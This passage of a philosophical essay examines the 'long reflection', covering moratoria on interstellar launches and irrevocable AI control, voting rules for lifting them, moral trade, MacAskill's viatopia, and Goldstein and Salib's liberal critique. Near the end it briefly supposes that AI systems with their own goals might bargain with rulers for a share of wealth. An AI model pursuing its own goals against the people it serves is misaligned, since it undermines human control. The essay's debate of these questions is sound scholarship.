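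Deciding who should vote on ending a moratorium is also hard. The simplest rule gives a vote to everyone able to do the act, but Bostrom and colleagues point out that this excludes people who never developed the ability because they thought the act was wrong. If only countries with starships could vote on settling the stars, those most opposed would have no say. A country that intends to launch regardless of the result is also a problem, because its vote would influence what the others do without requiring it to give up anything.

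Liability appeals to liberals because it lets people act without asking permission. Goldstein and Salib mention it as a standard way to make people pay for the harm they do to others. It has occasionally worked between states, as when the Soviet Union paid Canada C$3 million after one of its nuclear-powered satellites scattered debris across the Canadian north in 1978.

Liability works badly for the acts on the defender's list. Suppose a company worth $10 billion considers a project with a 1% chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is $100 million, a thousandth of the harm. Compulsory insurance helps a little, because insurers have a reason to demand precautions. But no insurer could pay $10 trillion either, and after an extinction nobody could make a claim. States have been slow to accept liability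 even for smaller harms. They adopted an annex on environmental emergencies in Antarctica in 2005, but it is still not in force. Liability is better suited to the many repairable mistakes that a minimal reflection leaves off its list.

A federation could do more than a treaty because its officers could act inside member states. Even Goldstein and Salib imagine something similar for a civilisation spread across space. They describe "a vast hierarchy of federated levels", in which rules weaken as they cover more worlds and large regions share a few constitutional ground rules. A defender of the minimal version could accept nearly all of this and argue only about what the ground rules should include.

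Federations tend to outgrow their original powers. The United States Constitution lists the powers of Congress, including the power to regulate commerce between the states. In 1942, the Supreme Court held that this power allowed Congress to limit the wheat a farmer grew to feed his own animals. A federal body's power to prevent "irreversible" acts would be even easier to expand, because "irreversible" is vaguer than "commerce." Its members could reduce the danger by naming the particular acts it may prevent, such as launching a ship beyond the solar system, and requiring a new agreement for each addition.

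### MacAskill's proposals for space and AI

In the 2025 essay, MacAskill lists ways to keep options open, and warns that many of them may be misguided or even harmful. For space, he suggests using treaties or decisions by leading countries, especially the United States, to delay large-scale mining and settlement. The limits might be outright bans, a requirement for multilateral approval, or informal norms. They could also take an "if... then" form, applying only once the space economy reached, for example, 1% of the size of Earth's. Governments might accept such a rule more easily now, while the condition seems remote and nobody knows who would lose from it.

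MacAskill's most specific suggestion is a clause for new space laws and treaties. It would make travel beyond the solar system, or ownership of anything there, conditional on international agreement, or else allow such journeys only for verified scientific purposes. He thinks a negotiator could probably get the clause included without much resistance. He may be right, but if people accept it because they don't take it seriously, it may not survive once someone does.

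He would also have major new laws and institutions expire unless people renewed them, perhaps every 20 years. He cites Intelsat, the international project that built the first global communications satellite network. It began under interim agreements, which helped persuade other countries to join the United States in the project. Negotiations for permanent agreements started after five years, and the permanent agreements took effect four years later.

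Expiry dates are probably the best answer to the paradox, because an enforcer that needs regular renewal is much less likely to become permanent. But they also weaken the limits. If a limit had a 95% chance of renewal every 20 years, it would have about a 90% chance of lasting through two renewals and a 77% chance through five. Over 10,000 years it would almost certainly lapse. Temporary limits therefore suit a reflection of decades much better than the one MacAskill first described.

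MacAskill wants to slow an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems rapidly speed up AI progress. His options include compulsory safety tests for AI systems that help develop other AI systems, and international caps on how many chips or power stations countries build each year. He doubts that laws could slow improvements in software much. Any country that slowed down would also worry that a rival might secretly race ahead. But he thinks neither American nor Chinese leaders would want an economy that doubled every six months, and that each side's spies would soon notice if the other broke an agreement. The two countries could then start with small pledges and continue as long as both kept them.

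He also wants to make it harder for anyone to seize power with AI, by requiring AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with coups, and by having armies buy AI from several suppliers. These rules restrict rulers and generals more than the public, and a liberal could support them without believing in a long reflection.

The minimal version's rules on interstellar journeys and irrevocable transfers of control fall well short of the general bans on space settlement and AI development that Goldstein and Salib ask about. MacAskill's caps on chips and power stations go further, because they hold back ordinary growth. If the rule on transfers of control worked only with such caps in place, the critics would be largely right about AI.

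The critics' own plan for property rights in space also involves force. Goldstein and Salib would trust trade and competition law to correct the results even if the first arrivals became the owners, and they point out that the United States broke up Standard Oil. But Standard Oil was within reach of American courts, and no court on Earth could break up a monopoly 100 light years away. Somebody would also have to keep everyone else off the first settler's property.

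### How much force is left

Some coercion would remain. It is ordinary in one respect, since governments already forbid acts that only risk harming others, such as driving drunk or running a nuclear reactor without a licence. A ban on launching starships would directly affect very few people and would not require anyone to change their job, religion or family life.

Ordinary laws can be useful even when people break them. American police solve only a little over half of murders, but the law against murder is still well worth having. But a rule against an irreversible act may fail completely the first time somebody breaks it, so punishing offenders afterwards is not enough. Enforcers have to stop the act beforehand, which means watching people who have done nothing wrong.

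The number of people inspectors would have to watch depends on the act they are trying to prevent. A 1,000-tonne ship needs at least as much energy to reach a tenth of the speed of light as humanity now uses in about eight months. No one could hide that, so inspectors could leave almost everyone alone. But a one-kilogram probe needs only a millionth as much, about the yearly electricity use of 12,000 American homes. If such a probe could build copies of itself on arrival, inspectors would have to watch far more people. AI might be even harder to monitor, because although inspectors can count chips and power stations, they might have to examine a government's software and chain of command to find out whether it had made a transfer of control irrevocable.

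The ban on interstellar travel also limits the right to leave, which protects people in every other part of a distributed reflection. A persecuted minority might want to go where no majority could follow. Defenders of the ban can offer the minority a settlement elsewhere in the solar system, but its persecutors could still reach it there. Ordinary criminal law rarely stops innocent people from leaving a country for good, and liberals usually condemn governments that do.

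Finally, the offender might be a state. If a great power ignored protests and sanctions and prepared to launch, the others could stop it only by attacking the launch site, and they might reasonably decide that a war would be worse than the launch. Treaties can make this less likely by giving every power a reason to wait, but they cannot guarantee that every power will. A world government might come closer to guaranteeing it, but would bring back the danger that led defenders of decentralized versions to look for an alternative.

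For starships, then, the remaining coercion looks like a strict licensing law, except that people could not escape it by leaving and states might have to go to war to enforce it. For AI, the coercion could become much more intrusive than ordinary law if outsiders had no other way to check who was in control.

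## Ending the reflection without a final verdict

Whoever enforces limits on starships and AI during the long reflection also has to know when to lift them. In early statements of the idea, people lift the limits once they have worked out what is valuable, and critics worry about what people would then do with the answer. Defenders who want a less strict condition for ending the reflection have to explain how it can end if nobody ever reaches a verdict.

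### Acting for good on the right answer

The finality charge starts from the assumption that the reflection succeeds and people learn which future is best. Any later change of course could then only do harm, so people who care about the outcome would have a reason to make change impossible, perhaps by building the verdict into AI systems that carry it out forever. They could do this out of confidence in the verdict, without being cruel or hungry for power. Ord never recommends making change impossible, but he does make a final answer the ultimate aim of the reflection.

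Whether to make a verdict permanent can depend heavily on how confident people are in it. Suppose, using invented numbers, that people are 95% sure of a verdict, and the future is worth 100 if they are right and nothing if they are wrong. Making the verdict permanent has an expected value of 95. If they act on it but stay able to change course, later people might find and repair half of any errors, which would raise the expected value to 97.5. But later people might also abandon a correct verdict. If that risk reduces the expected value by 2%, flexibility is worth about 95.6, slightly more than permanence. Above about 96% confidence, making the verdict permanent has the higher expected value.

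This is awkward for defenders, since people reflect to become more confident, but they would also become more confident if they had all drifted into the same mistake. *Reading List Preview* shares that worry and considers surveying the whole range of possible moral views as a safeguard, but doubts that anyone could tell when the survey was complete.

Goldstein and Salib give a political reason to avoid a permanent decision. In a democracy, the losers of an election accept the result because they expect another chance to win. Voters also don't need to know in advance which policies are best, as long as they can tell when things are going badly and remove the people in charge. A vote that settled the future permanently would take away the losers' next chance, and with it their best reason to accept defeat peacefully.

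### A reflection that nobody can end

Hanson, by contrast, worries that the reflection might never end. In *Long reflection is crazy bad idea*, he argues that centuries without major change would lead many people to see a static world of debate as proper, or even ideal. If ending the reflection required a strong consensus, a small group that liked it could veto every proposal to stop.

The Polish–Lithuanian parliament had a veto of this kind. From 1652, a single deputy could break up a session and cancel everything it had agreed. Many nobles came to see this power as essential to their freedom, even though foreign rulers bribed deputies to use it. Parliament abolished the veto only in 1791, and by 1795 neighbouring powers had divided up the whole country.

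The minimal version weakens Hanson's argument, because people who live with growth and new technology would have less chance to get used to a static world. They could still grow attached to one of the limits. After 300 years without starships, some people might consider the untouched galaxy sacred, and a consensus rule would let them block its settlement.

A defender of the long reflection has to make it neither too easy nor too hard to end. An overconfident majority may lock in a mistake if ending it is easy, but a minority may be able to prolong it indefinitely if ending it is very difficult.

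### One month at a time

MacAskill suggests starting with a very short reflection and letting people extend it. Forethought's *Bootstrapping to Viatopia* introduces the idea through a danger he calls lock-in escape velocity. The leaders of a world government might secure their power for 10 years, use those years to secure another 20, and use those 20 to secure another 40. They could end up ruling forever even if they never planned to.

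MacAskill thinks people could use the same dynamic to get more time to think. In his main example, AI progress speeds up sharply and the leading country pauses development of its most advanced systems for one month. During that month, people may discover questions they cannot answer in time, so they add a second month, and then perhaps several more. They make each decision with better AI advice and a clearer view of the situation than anyone has today.

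MacAskill applies the same method to a constitution. Once people have built AI systems that match human abilities and do what people intend, the leading country invites representatives of every country to a one-month convention, where they must settle matters such as who gets the resources of space and what rights AI systems have. If a month is too short, they can adopt a temporary constitution for a year and then negotiate again. He also hopes that decision-makers who reflect a little will realise they ought to reflect much more.

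A pause that lapses unless people extend it reverses the default that worries Hanson, because a small group that loves waiting cannot prolong it alone. But if an extension needs everyone's agreement, a small group eager to act can end the pause by refusing. Requiring consensus therefore favors whatever happens when people fail to agree, which may be waiting or acting.

Longer extensions make a long reflection far more likely, but they also give people fewer chances to change their minds. Suppose people want to turn a one-month pause into a reflection of about fifty years. If they extend it by one month at a time, they must renew it 599 times, and even a 99% chance of renewal each time gives them only about a 0.24% chance of reaching fifty years. If each renewal instead doubles the total length, ten renewals take them past 85 years, and a 90% chance of renewal each time gives them a 35% chance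 of getting that far.

A commenter on the forum version of Forethought's post made the related objection that a convention that binds the world for a month and then for a year might be sliding into lock-in, even if its members think they are deliberating. The commenter also questioned the comparison with rulers. Rulers want power throughout, so they have a clear reason to use ten years of it to get twenty more. It is less clear why one extension of the convention should lead to another, since the delegates' motives may change as they reflect.

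The danger is greatest if the people who write the temporary constitution also control the next negotiation. Rules could reduce it by forbidding a temporary constitution from changing who attends the next convention, or from giving anyone property or weapons that they could not later be made to give up. MacAskill does not propose these rules. In a related sketch of a convention, he expects the United States to make most of the final decisions, because a more equal arrangement would be much less politically feasible.

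Another commenter warned that saying all this openly could drive away allies. People who want AI to develop quickly might tolerate a one-month pause, but not if its supporters describe it as the start of a much longer one. The commenter still did not want supporters to hide the idea.

Competition from rivals also limits how many times the pause can be extended. MacAskill thinks the leading country could pause for a month by itself and stay ahead. But if it started with a six-month lead and its rivals kept working, six one-month pauses would use up that lead. After the first few extensions, the pause would need the kind of international agreement that a one-month pause was meant to avoid.

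### What the delegates in Philadelphia left open

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, Wiblin compared MacAskill's approach to founding a new country. The founders may disagree about what the laws should be but still agree on how to make them. MacAskill called this a great analogy and pointed to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787, where a few dozen men debated for several months and agreed mainly on a set of procedures. The system they locked in allowed free debate, experiments and later changes. Giving absolute power to one family would also have locked in a system, but one with far less room to develop.

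The history is also relevant to Hanson's veto. Under the Articles of Confederation, the earlier agreement between the states, every state had to approve an amendment. In 1782, Rhode Island alone blocked a national tax on imports that the government badly needed. The delegates in Philadelphia ignored the rule and declared that their constitution would take effect among the ratifying states as soon as nine of the thirteen approved it. Rhode Island did not join until 1790. People designing a long reflection would want a lawful way to end it, so that nobody had to break the rules.

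The analogy is less encouraging about how well a procedure corrects mistakes. The constitution stopped Congress from banning the import of enslaved people before 1808, and it barred any amendment to that clause until then. It also counted three-fifths of the enslaved population in allocating seats in the House of Representatives, although enslaved people could not vote. This gave slave states extra votes in the process that might have ended slavery. Americans abolished slavery only after a civil war that killed more than 600,000 people.

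The delegates left many outcomes open, but they decided who could take part in choosing them. A convention on the future of space would face the same question about people not yet born, animals and any AI systems that can suffer. If it left them out, the people who gained from the omission might control every later attempt to correct it.

### Why people may never agree

A procedure could lead to a verdict that everyone accepts if people's values converged, as MacAskill hoped in 2018, but he now doubts that they will. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, he and Fin Moorhouse think it unlikely that most people with power would come to hold the correct moral view and want to act on it, even under good conditions and with the help of superintelligent advisers.

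They argue that today's moral agreement is weak evidence that people would still agree after much more reflection, because they have done so little of it so far. Two people who set off from the same spot in directions one degree apart are only about 17 centimetres apart after 10 metres, but about 1.7 miles apart after 100 miles. People could also use advanced technology to change their own minds and bodies, which would give their values many more ways to diverge.

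If there are moral facts, they may seem strange or even alien to most people. People might learn these facts and feel no wish to act on them. If believing a moral truth automatically motivates people, they might instead avoid learning it, much as some people avoid hearing about their duty to give to charity.

If there are no moral facts, different people have little reason to reach exactly the same moral views. Even two people who agree that only happiness matters have to decide which experiences are the happiest and what kinds of brain or computer can produce the most of them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think few possible futures come close to the best, so a small disagreement about this could lose most of the value by one person's standards or the other's.

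Goldstein and Salib reply that avoiding moral truth makes it harder to spread one's beliefs. A visionary who retreats to the desert can keep their beliefs pure but wins no followers. To spread those beliefs, they have to preach to other people, and then they risk hearing a good argument against them. If open debate favours truth, people who avoid debate should lose influence over time. Goldstein and Salib recognise that debate may not favour truth, because ideas can also spread by being catchy.

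MacAskill is very uncertain whether people would converge. He told 80,000 Hours that large parts of humanity might, or that all eight billion people might end up with quite different views. He thought the most likely failure was that people would accept an argument and then not act on it, as many do with the case for vegetarianism.

These doubts weaken the case for a final verdict more than the case for reflecting. If people do not converge, anyone who imposes a final answer is imposing one group's opinion on the rest. Waiting for everyone to agree would mean waiting forever, which is what Hanson fears. That leaves some form of compromise, which was Ord's last resort and is now MacAskill's preferred option.

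### A trade over distant galaxies

Moral trade can do better than splitting everything equally, because people with different values often care about different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a majority with fairly ordinary moral views and a smaller group of total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible wherever it occurs. The majority could turn the Milky Way into its idea of a good society, and the utilitarians could have all the other reachable galaxies.

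Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10,000 galaxies are reachable, including our own. The majority holds 90% of the claim to each galaxy and the utilitarians hold 10%. The majority cares mostly about what happens nearby, so it assigns 99 of its 100 possible points to the Milky Way and one point to the other 9,999 galaxies combined. The utilitarians value every galaxy equally.

| Arrangement | Value to the majority | Value to the utilitarians |
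|---|---|---|
| They divide every galaxy 90 to 10 | 90 | 10 |
| The majority takes the Milky Way, and the utilitarians take the rest | 99 | 99.99 |
| The majority takes the Milky Way and 80% of the rest | 99.8 | about 20 |

Both groups prefer the second and third arrangements to the first, and neither has to persuade the other of anything. If the majority insists on the third instead of the second, it gains less than one point and the utilitarians lose about 80. Trade makes a good compromise possible, but the groups' bargaining power determines whether they reach it.

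Trade also helps much less when both groups want as many resources as they can get. Suppose two groups of utilitarians each hold half the galaxies but disagree about which kind of happy life is best, and each thinks the other's favourite is only a tenth as good as its own. Without a deal, each group gets 55% of the value it would get if its favourite filled every galaxy, with 50% coming from its own half and 5% from the other's. Both would gain from creating a hybrid life everywhere only if each thought the hybrid was more than 55% as good as its favourite. MacAskill guesses that such hybrids would be rare.

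Goldstein and Salib think this is too gloomy, because it treats total resources as fixed. One civilisation could specialise in propulsion and another in turning matter into computers. By trading, they would reach more galaxies before the expansion of space put them out of range, and get more out of each one. This seems right, so even people with rival aims can have something to trade. But each group would still regard the other's larger share as mostly wasted.

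### Threats, rulers and bans

MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that extortion was his biggest worry about a world of widely shared power and trade. If people start paying farmers to close factory farms, someone could threaten to open the cruellest farm imaginable unless they are paid too. It may be impossible to tell whether that person would have opened it anyway. A group that cares about suffering is especially easy to threaten, and may be less willing to make threats of its own.

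Even rare threats could do enormous damage if people carried them out. Suppose people spend 1% of all resources on carrying out threats, and a moral view counts the resulting suffering 100 times as heavily as the happiness the same resources could have produced. The happiness from the other 99% adds 99 points and the suffering subtracts 100, so on this view the whole future is slightly worse than nothing. MacAskill and Moorhouse are unsure whether the parties could agree on a stable legal system that prevents such threats, and they admit they have not studied the problem in depth.

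Concentrated power would undermine trade in a different way, because a moral view can be represented in trade only if some people hold it and have something to offer. If one person in 1,000 would come to hold the correct view, ten rulers picked at random would have about a 1% chance of including such a person, while ten thousand would almost certainly include one. Real rulers would probably be less likely to hold it than people picked at random, since those who have won total power in the past include Stalin, Hitler and Mao.

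Democracies could also prevent good trades. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that a majority might ban something it finds pointless or distasteful, even if a minority values it above everything else. In the galaxy example, the majority might make the utilitarians' favourite kind of life illegal everywhere. It would gain almost nothing by its own standards, while the utilitarians would lose nearly all the value of their 9,999 galaxies.

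A successful trade is a kind of ending to the reflection, and it might be hard to undo. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, which would help groups that do not trust each other. But these contracts would also bind descendants who never agreed to them. For example, the majority's great-grandchildren might come to care about distant galaxies that their ancestors had already traded away.

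Parties could limit this problem by fixing only who owns what and leaving each group free to change its mind about how to use its share. They could also put off trades that involve leaving the solar system, as the minimal version already requires. Still, replacing the verdict with moral trade would require people to accept a permanent division of property, even though they would no longer have to accept a single answer.

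### When an AI returns the verdict

Having an AI system do the whole reflection quickly and report the answer would not necessarily remove the need for this bargaining, because the defender would then face Goldstein and Salib's dilemma: forcing people to obey an unwelcome verdict is illiberal, but an AI that is only allowed to argue for it may change very little.

MacAskill and Moorhouse are similarly doubtful about persuasion, because an argument that would convince someone after millions of years of thought may leave them unmoved after a week. They compare the task to explaining the importance of online privacy to a Sumerian priest in 2500 BC. Torges, who holds that people change their values only at the pace of a human life, would expect the same result.

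A defender could accept the liberal option and argue that a small shift in opinion might still change the world a great deal. Suppose the AI recommends filling distant galaxies with happy lives and convinces only a tenth of humanity. In the trade above, a group with a tenth of the claims could end up with 99.99% of what it wanted. The AI would not need to convince the majority if the majority cared mainly about something else. This reply is a reconstruction, and it works only for verdicts that a minority can carry out with its own share.

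Each community could also decide for itself whether to accept the verdict. A city might vote to follow the AI's advice on how to live, while its neighbours ignored it and watched the results. Residents who disagreed could leave. Communities would probably consult different AI systems, so they might also find out whether the systems agreed.

Consent of this kind works well for advice about how to live but poorly for claims about what nobody may do. Suppose the AI concludes that certain computer programs suffer terribly and that no one should run them. A community that accepts this can stop running them itself, but the programs in the next city will go on suffering. People who believe the verdict would want to enforce it everywhere, as opponents of slavery did. They might be right to do so, but they would have to win that argument through ordinary politics.

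Consent also fails for acts that affect everyone, such as launching self-copying probes. For these cases, a defender could let the AI delay an act but not order one. If the AI found a serious moral objection to a launch, people would have to wait a fixed time, perhaps ten years, and then decide for themselves. The British House of Lords can similarly delay most bills for about a year but not block them. The AI's delay would have to be short and impossible to repeat, or the AI would have the kind of permanent veto that Hanson fears humans would hold.

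Goldstein and Salib may also underestimate how far people would be persuaded. Torges expects people to defer heavily to AI on matters of fact, and MacAskill expects them to hand over more and more of their decisions. After twenty years of good advice from AI about medicine and money, many might accept its moral advice without examining it. The verdict could then take effect without force and without anyone having checked it. People would still be free to reject it, but that freedom would protect them less as they stopped using it.

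### Three ways to lift the limits

People still need a rule for when to allow an act they have put off. They could require consensus, require a supermajority, or decide on each act separately instead of voting on the reflection as a whole.

Ord's endnotes in *The Precipice* lend some support to requiring a supermajority. He considers a principle of minimising lock-in, and suggests that people might delay an option that would close off many others, or require a large supermajority to choose it, rather than rule it out. His example is deliberate extinction, which he would make very hard to choose but not impossible, in case people someday have good reason to want it. He notes that constitutions often work this way.

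Suppose 20 groups of countries vote on whether to allow an act. If the act is good, each group has a 90% chance of approving it. If it is bad, each has a 40% chance of approving it. The groups judge independently, and they vote once every ten years.

| Rule | Chance that a good act passes in one vote | Chance that a bad act passes in one vote | Chance that a bad act passes at least once in 1,000 years |
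|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus of all 20 | 12% | about 1 in 90 million | about 1 in 900,000 |
| Two-thirds (14 of 20) | 99.8% | 0.65% | 48% |

Requiring consensus risks a permanent veto. If each group decided afresh at every vote, the 12% chance of agreement would mean that the act passed after about eight votes on average. But if one group has made waiting part of its religion, as Hanson's argument suggests some might, it will refuse every time and the act will never pass.

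The last column shows why a supermajority rule risks premature lock-in. Supporters of an irreversible act can try again ten years after voters reject it, but once voters approve it, no later vote can undo it. A rule that works very well for a single vote can therefore fail over a long reflection, because each new vote is another chance to approve an irreversible act by mistake.

In the example, requiring two successful votes in a row would cut the chance that a bad act passes within 1,000 years from 48% to about 0.4%. A good act would still have a 99.5% chance of passing at the first attempt. The benefit would be much smaller if the same mistake lasted from one vote to the next, as beliefs about slavery did for centuries. Sweden has a similar rule for its fundamental laws, which parliament can change only by voting for the same text twice, with a general election in between.

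If people decide on each act separately, they still need a voting rule, but they don't need to end the reflection. They could allow a probe to a nearby star while keeping the ban on giving AI systems irrevocable control. A veto would do less damage because it would block only one act. Of the three rules, this one comes closest to Ord's test for each bold step and best fits the minimal version.

When people make each decision separately, they can lock in a future without ever voting for it. They might allow one country to settle a few stars, later recognise its property there, and then let it defend that property with AI systems. Each decision could look reasonable but would make the next one harder to refuse. MacAskill warns that lock-in can happen gradually in this way. Before each vote, people would therefore have to consider the proposed act together with everything they had already allowed,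 and ask how much of the future would still be open afterwards.

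## Whether the reflection protects the pluralism its critics want

Goldstein and Salib want a future in which people with different values can keep living by them. Most defenders of a looser reflection want the same thing, and they can argue that their critics need the reflection too. On this view, the greatest threat to a liberal future is that one group could gain the power to impose its values permanently, and agreeing on a few limits in advance would help prevent that.

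### The argument and who makes it

The argument has three premises. Pluralism survives only as long as nobody can lock in their own values, people will not be safe from such a lock-in by default, and a long reflection would make them safer. If all three are true, anyone who values pluralism has a reason to support the reflection.

Nobody seems to have published this exact argument, but MacAskill asserts most of it. *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* quotes a passage from his book in which he says that if some lock-in is coming anyway, open-minded and morally exploratory values would be better than narrow ones, but that "transparently removing the risk of value lock-in altogether is even better". His critics largely agree about the danger. Schliesser thinks the absence of empire helps pluralism, and Goldstein and Salib list preventing dominance among the merits of liberal democracy.

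The critics and defenders disagree mainly about whether safety comes by default. In his viatopia essay for Forethought, MacAskill warns that without a positive vision, people will get whatever markets and geopolitics happen to produce, which could be far worse than what was possible. Goldstein and Salib expect markets and democracy to do much better.

The premise that a reflection would make people safer is mostly a reconstruction. Thinking about what is valuable does not stop anyone from seizing power, so the protection would have to come from the limits on irreversible acts. MacAskill does describe one way such limits could help. If everyone knew that nobody was going to lock in their values, nobody would need to lock in their own first, and rivals would have less reason to skimp on AI safety or use military force.

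Suppose, using invented numbers, that each of two great powers values a shared future at 80 and its rival's victory at 0. Racing is worth 70 to a power if its rival waits, since haste might cause a disaster, and 40 if the rival races too. A power then does better by waiting if it is more than 80% sure its rival will wait, and by racing if it is less sure than that. So a promise to wait does little to prevent a race unless outsiders can check it. If a power instead valued racing against a rival that waits at 85, it would race however sure it was, so assurance works only when both powers would rather share the future than control it alone.

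### Viatopia

Since January 2026, MacAskill has presented the long reflection as one example of viatopia, his broader idea of a society on track for one of the best futures without having chosen which. He compares viatopia to the higher ground that lost travellers climb to before they know where to go. Other candidates he mentions are Nozick's framework for utopia, his own morally exploratory world, and the blogger Scott Alexander's "Archipelago", a similar scheme of separate communities.

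A footnote defines viatopia more exactly, as a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. A best feasible outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would judge today. *No Easy Eutopia*, an essay by MacAskill and Moorhouse, defines a near-best future as one with at least 90% of the value of a best feasible one. So a society with a 56% chance of a future at exactly 90%, and a 44% chance of a worthless one, would just qualify as a viatopia (0.56 × 90% = 50.4%). A society can therefore be "on track" with only slightly better than even odds of a near-best future.

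MacAskill contrasts this aim with two others. Utopians describe an ideal society and try to build it, but from Plato's *Republic* onwards, their ideals have often looked appalling to later generations. The opposite approach is to solve the most urgent problems one at a time, which the philosopher Karl Popper called "piecemeal engineering" and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls "protopianism". MacAskill thinks this approach has a lot of merit, but he doubts that people can use it to decide which problems to put first when superintelligence brings many at once.

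Goldstein asked on the Effective Altruism Forum for a case where protopians and viatopians would act differently. About a month later, MacAskill described one to 80,000 Hours. If AI could soon prevent tens of millions of deaths a year, a protopian might develop it as fast as possible, while a viatopian might accept a delay to avoid a permanently bad future. Wiblin objected that an AI that might kill everyone soon is also an urgent problem. MacAskill answered that such a risk is harder to evaluate, and that protopianism gives people no way to say that one problem matters much more than another. But a piecemeal reformer can multiply the size of a harm by its probability, as insurers do. The approaches differ more clearly over harms that nobody alive would suffer, such as a slow narrowing of what later people can choose.

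MacAskill's provisional list of societal primary goods, modelled on Rawls, includes several that earlier liberals also valued. The list includes wealth, knowledge, the ability to avoid war and gain from trade, and a very low risk of catastrophe. For a society to steer well, he adds, people should keep a wide variety of futures possible, reflect on their own values, and organise debate so that better arguments win over time. These arrangements should be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn them.

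Several commenters on the forum version of Forethought's essay found gaps in this list. David Mathers noticed that it did not mention concentrations of power or wealth. MacAskill has since told 80,000 Hours that he strongly favours distributing power widely, partly because rulers whom nobody contradicts are less likely to reflect well. Mathers also asked why people who have been so bad at describing utopia should be better at describing viatopia. A partial answer is that viatopia requires much less agreement than utopia. A monk and a banker who disagree about the good life can still both want to avoid nuclear war.

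That answer works less well for debate. Wei Dai, another commenter, pointed out that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they may be unable to design a debate that favours the better ones until they have settled how to do philosophy. Liberals usually avoid this problem by protecting everyone's right to speak and leaving the outcome open. A viatopian can do the same, but then has no assurance that the better arguments will win.

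### Bailey's liberal MacAskill

Much of this could come from a liberal party's manifesto. The libertarian Ronald Bailey had already concluded, in his Reason review of *What We Owe the Future*, that longtermism should appeal to supporters of free markets and limited government. He pointed to a passage in which people work out their own visions of a good life, then cooperate and trade until everyone gets most of what they want. MacAskill adds that this could produce a very good world even if nobody had a moral vision. Bailey thought this process was close to how liberal institutions have brought about progress over the past two centuries.

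Bailey's reading fits the book better than it fits MacAskill's later work. MacAskill and Moorhouse now reject what they call "easygoing liberalism", on which a future would be mostly great if it had about ten times as many people as today, all of them richer and freer than people in rich countries are now. MacAskill thinks such a future could still miss most of what was possible. In Forethought's *Better Futures*, he says he comes close to expecting that, even if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. He still wants people to compromise and trade. But he now hopes that some of them will find out what is best and bargain for it, whereas a liberal can be satisfied with a compromise even if nobody in it has the right values.

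### What markets and democracy already do

Goldstein and Salib think writers like MacAskill have worried too much about outcomes and paid too little attention to institutions. They compare these writers to Karl Marx, who saw real dangers in industrial capitalism, such as falling wages and concentrated wealth, and predicted a crisis that would require a completely different society. Liberal institutions adjusted instead. Property rights and free contracts encouraged growth, and elected governments built welfare states. Nobody could have predicted the details, but Goldstein and Salib think such predictions were unnecessary.

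They give several reasons why markets and democracy would continue to prevent any one group from becoming dominant. In a market, the first owners of a resource often lose their lead, because they usually gain more by trading with people who know how to use it, and hoarding it encourages others to invent a substitute. Markets also bring out knowledge that people could not write down for a planner and reveal only when they choose between real products at real prices.

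In a democracy, leaders have to please a great many people. Suppose a ruler has $100 million to spend on keeping power. A dictator who needs only 100 generals can give each of them $1 million. An elected leader who needs ten million voters could give each only $10, so roads or hospitals are a better way to win their support. Political scientists call this selectorate theory.

Votes also make promises believable. If the poor threaten to revolt, the rich may promise to share their wealth, but everyone knows they could break it once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise much harder to break. Goldstein and Salib take this model from the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson.

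Goldstein and Salib apply the same reasoning to lock-in. *AGI and Lock-In*, a 2022 report by Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, argued that advanced AI could preserve an institution's values for millions of years, but it assumed that the institution already had "uncontested military and economic dominance". Goldstein and Salib answer that no institution has ever had such dominance. If AI emerges in liberal democracies, they see no obvious way for one to gain it, since elections, separated powers and individual rights exist partly to prevent that. They also doubt that people in a plural society would agree to a permanent consolidation of power, which democracy is supposed to prevent.

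This is a good reason to doubt that lock-in is likely, but it has two weaknesses. First, these protections mostly work inside countries. In the early twentieth century, Britain had competitive elections and independent courts while it ruled about a quarter of the world's people, most of whom had no say in choosing its government. A country could likewise use AI to dominate others while remaining fairly liberal at home, and no world parliament or court could stop it.

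The other weakness is that rulers have shared power largely because they needed people as soldiers, taxpayers and officials, or feared them as rebels. After the Reform Act of 1832, only about one in five men in England and Wales could vote, and it took decades of pressure to extend the vote to the rest. On Forethought's podcast, Goldstein and Salib themselves discussed how loyal AI officials and armies could make autocracy more competitive, since a dictator would no longer need many human supporters.

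Their paper suggests that future citizens might be more dangerous to rulers because powerful weapons may become cheap. But weapons that let ordinary citizens threaten a state would also let them threaten everyone else. The paper also suggests that AI systems with their own goals might bargain with rulers for a share of the wealth. That would protect the AI systems, but not necessarily anyone else.

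So the defenders seem to be right that safety will not come by default, at least if AI frees rulers from depending on people. Goldstein and Salib might not object much, since they reject complacency and say that liberal institutions will need updating, "perhaps radically". The remaining disagreement is about whether the updates should include a pause before certain acts.

### Whether anything new is left

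Goldstein and Salib oppose a long reflection, which they call "faint-hearted" liberalism. But they praise MacAskill's plans to prevent AI-enabled coups, give citizens access to superintelligent advisers and extend the rule of law to space.

The critics also argue that liberal societies already reflect, so it is unclear what the proposal adds. This argument is most relevant to the minimal version, which leaves ordinary life alone. But a society that is constantly reflecting can still act before it reaches a conclusion. In the 1880s, Europeans were free to argue about whether empire was just, and some condemned it. European governments went on to take over most of Africa anyway, and by 1914 they controlled about 90% of it. Opponents of empire eventually won the argument, and most African countries were independent by the end of the 1960s. But in 1964 African leaders agreed to keep the colonial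 borders, because redrawing them could have started wars across the continent.

Liberal debate corrected part of the error, which supports Goldstein and Salib, but it did so about eighty years late and only where people could still undo what their governments had done. The minimal version would add a rule that, for a few acts, debate has to come before the act. Governments have adopted such rules before, for example when they banned mining in Antarctica, but applying one to other star systems and irrevocable transfers of power to AI would be new.

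### A one-in-five chance of something better

Goldstein and Salib also worry that a viatopian might support a coup. They imagine a small group with good morals that could try to seize power, end democracy and steer society indefinitely. The coup has a 20% chance of success, and success would give society an expected value of 50% of the physical maximum. A liberal strategy would certainly produce a society with an expected value of 45%. The coup is worth only 10% in expectation (0.2 × 50), but only the coup has any chance of reaching the 50% that MacAskill's definition requires. Goldstein and Salib are not sure which a viatopian should choose.

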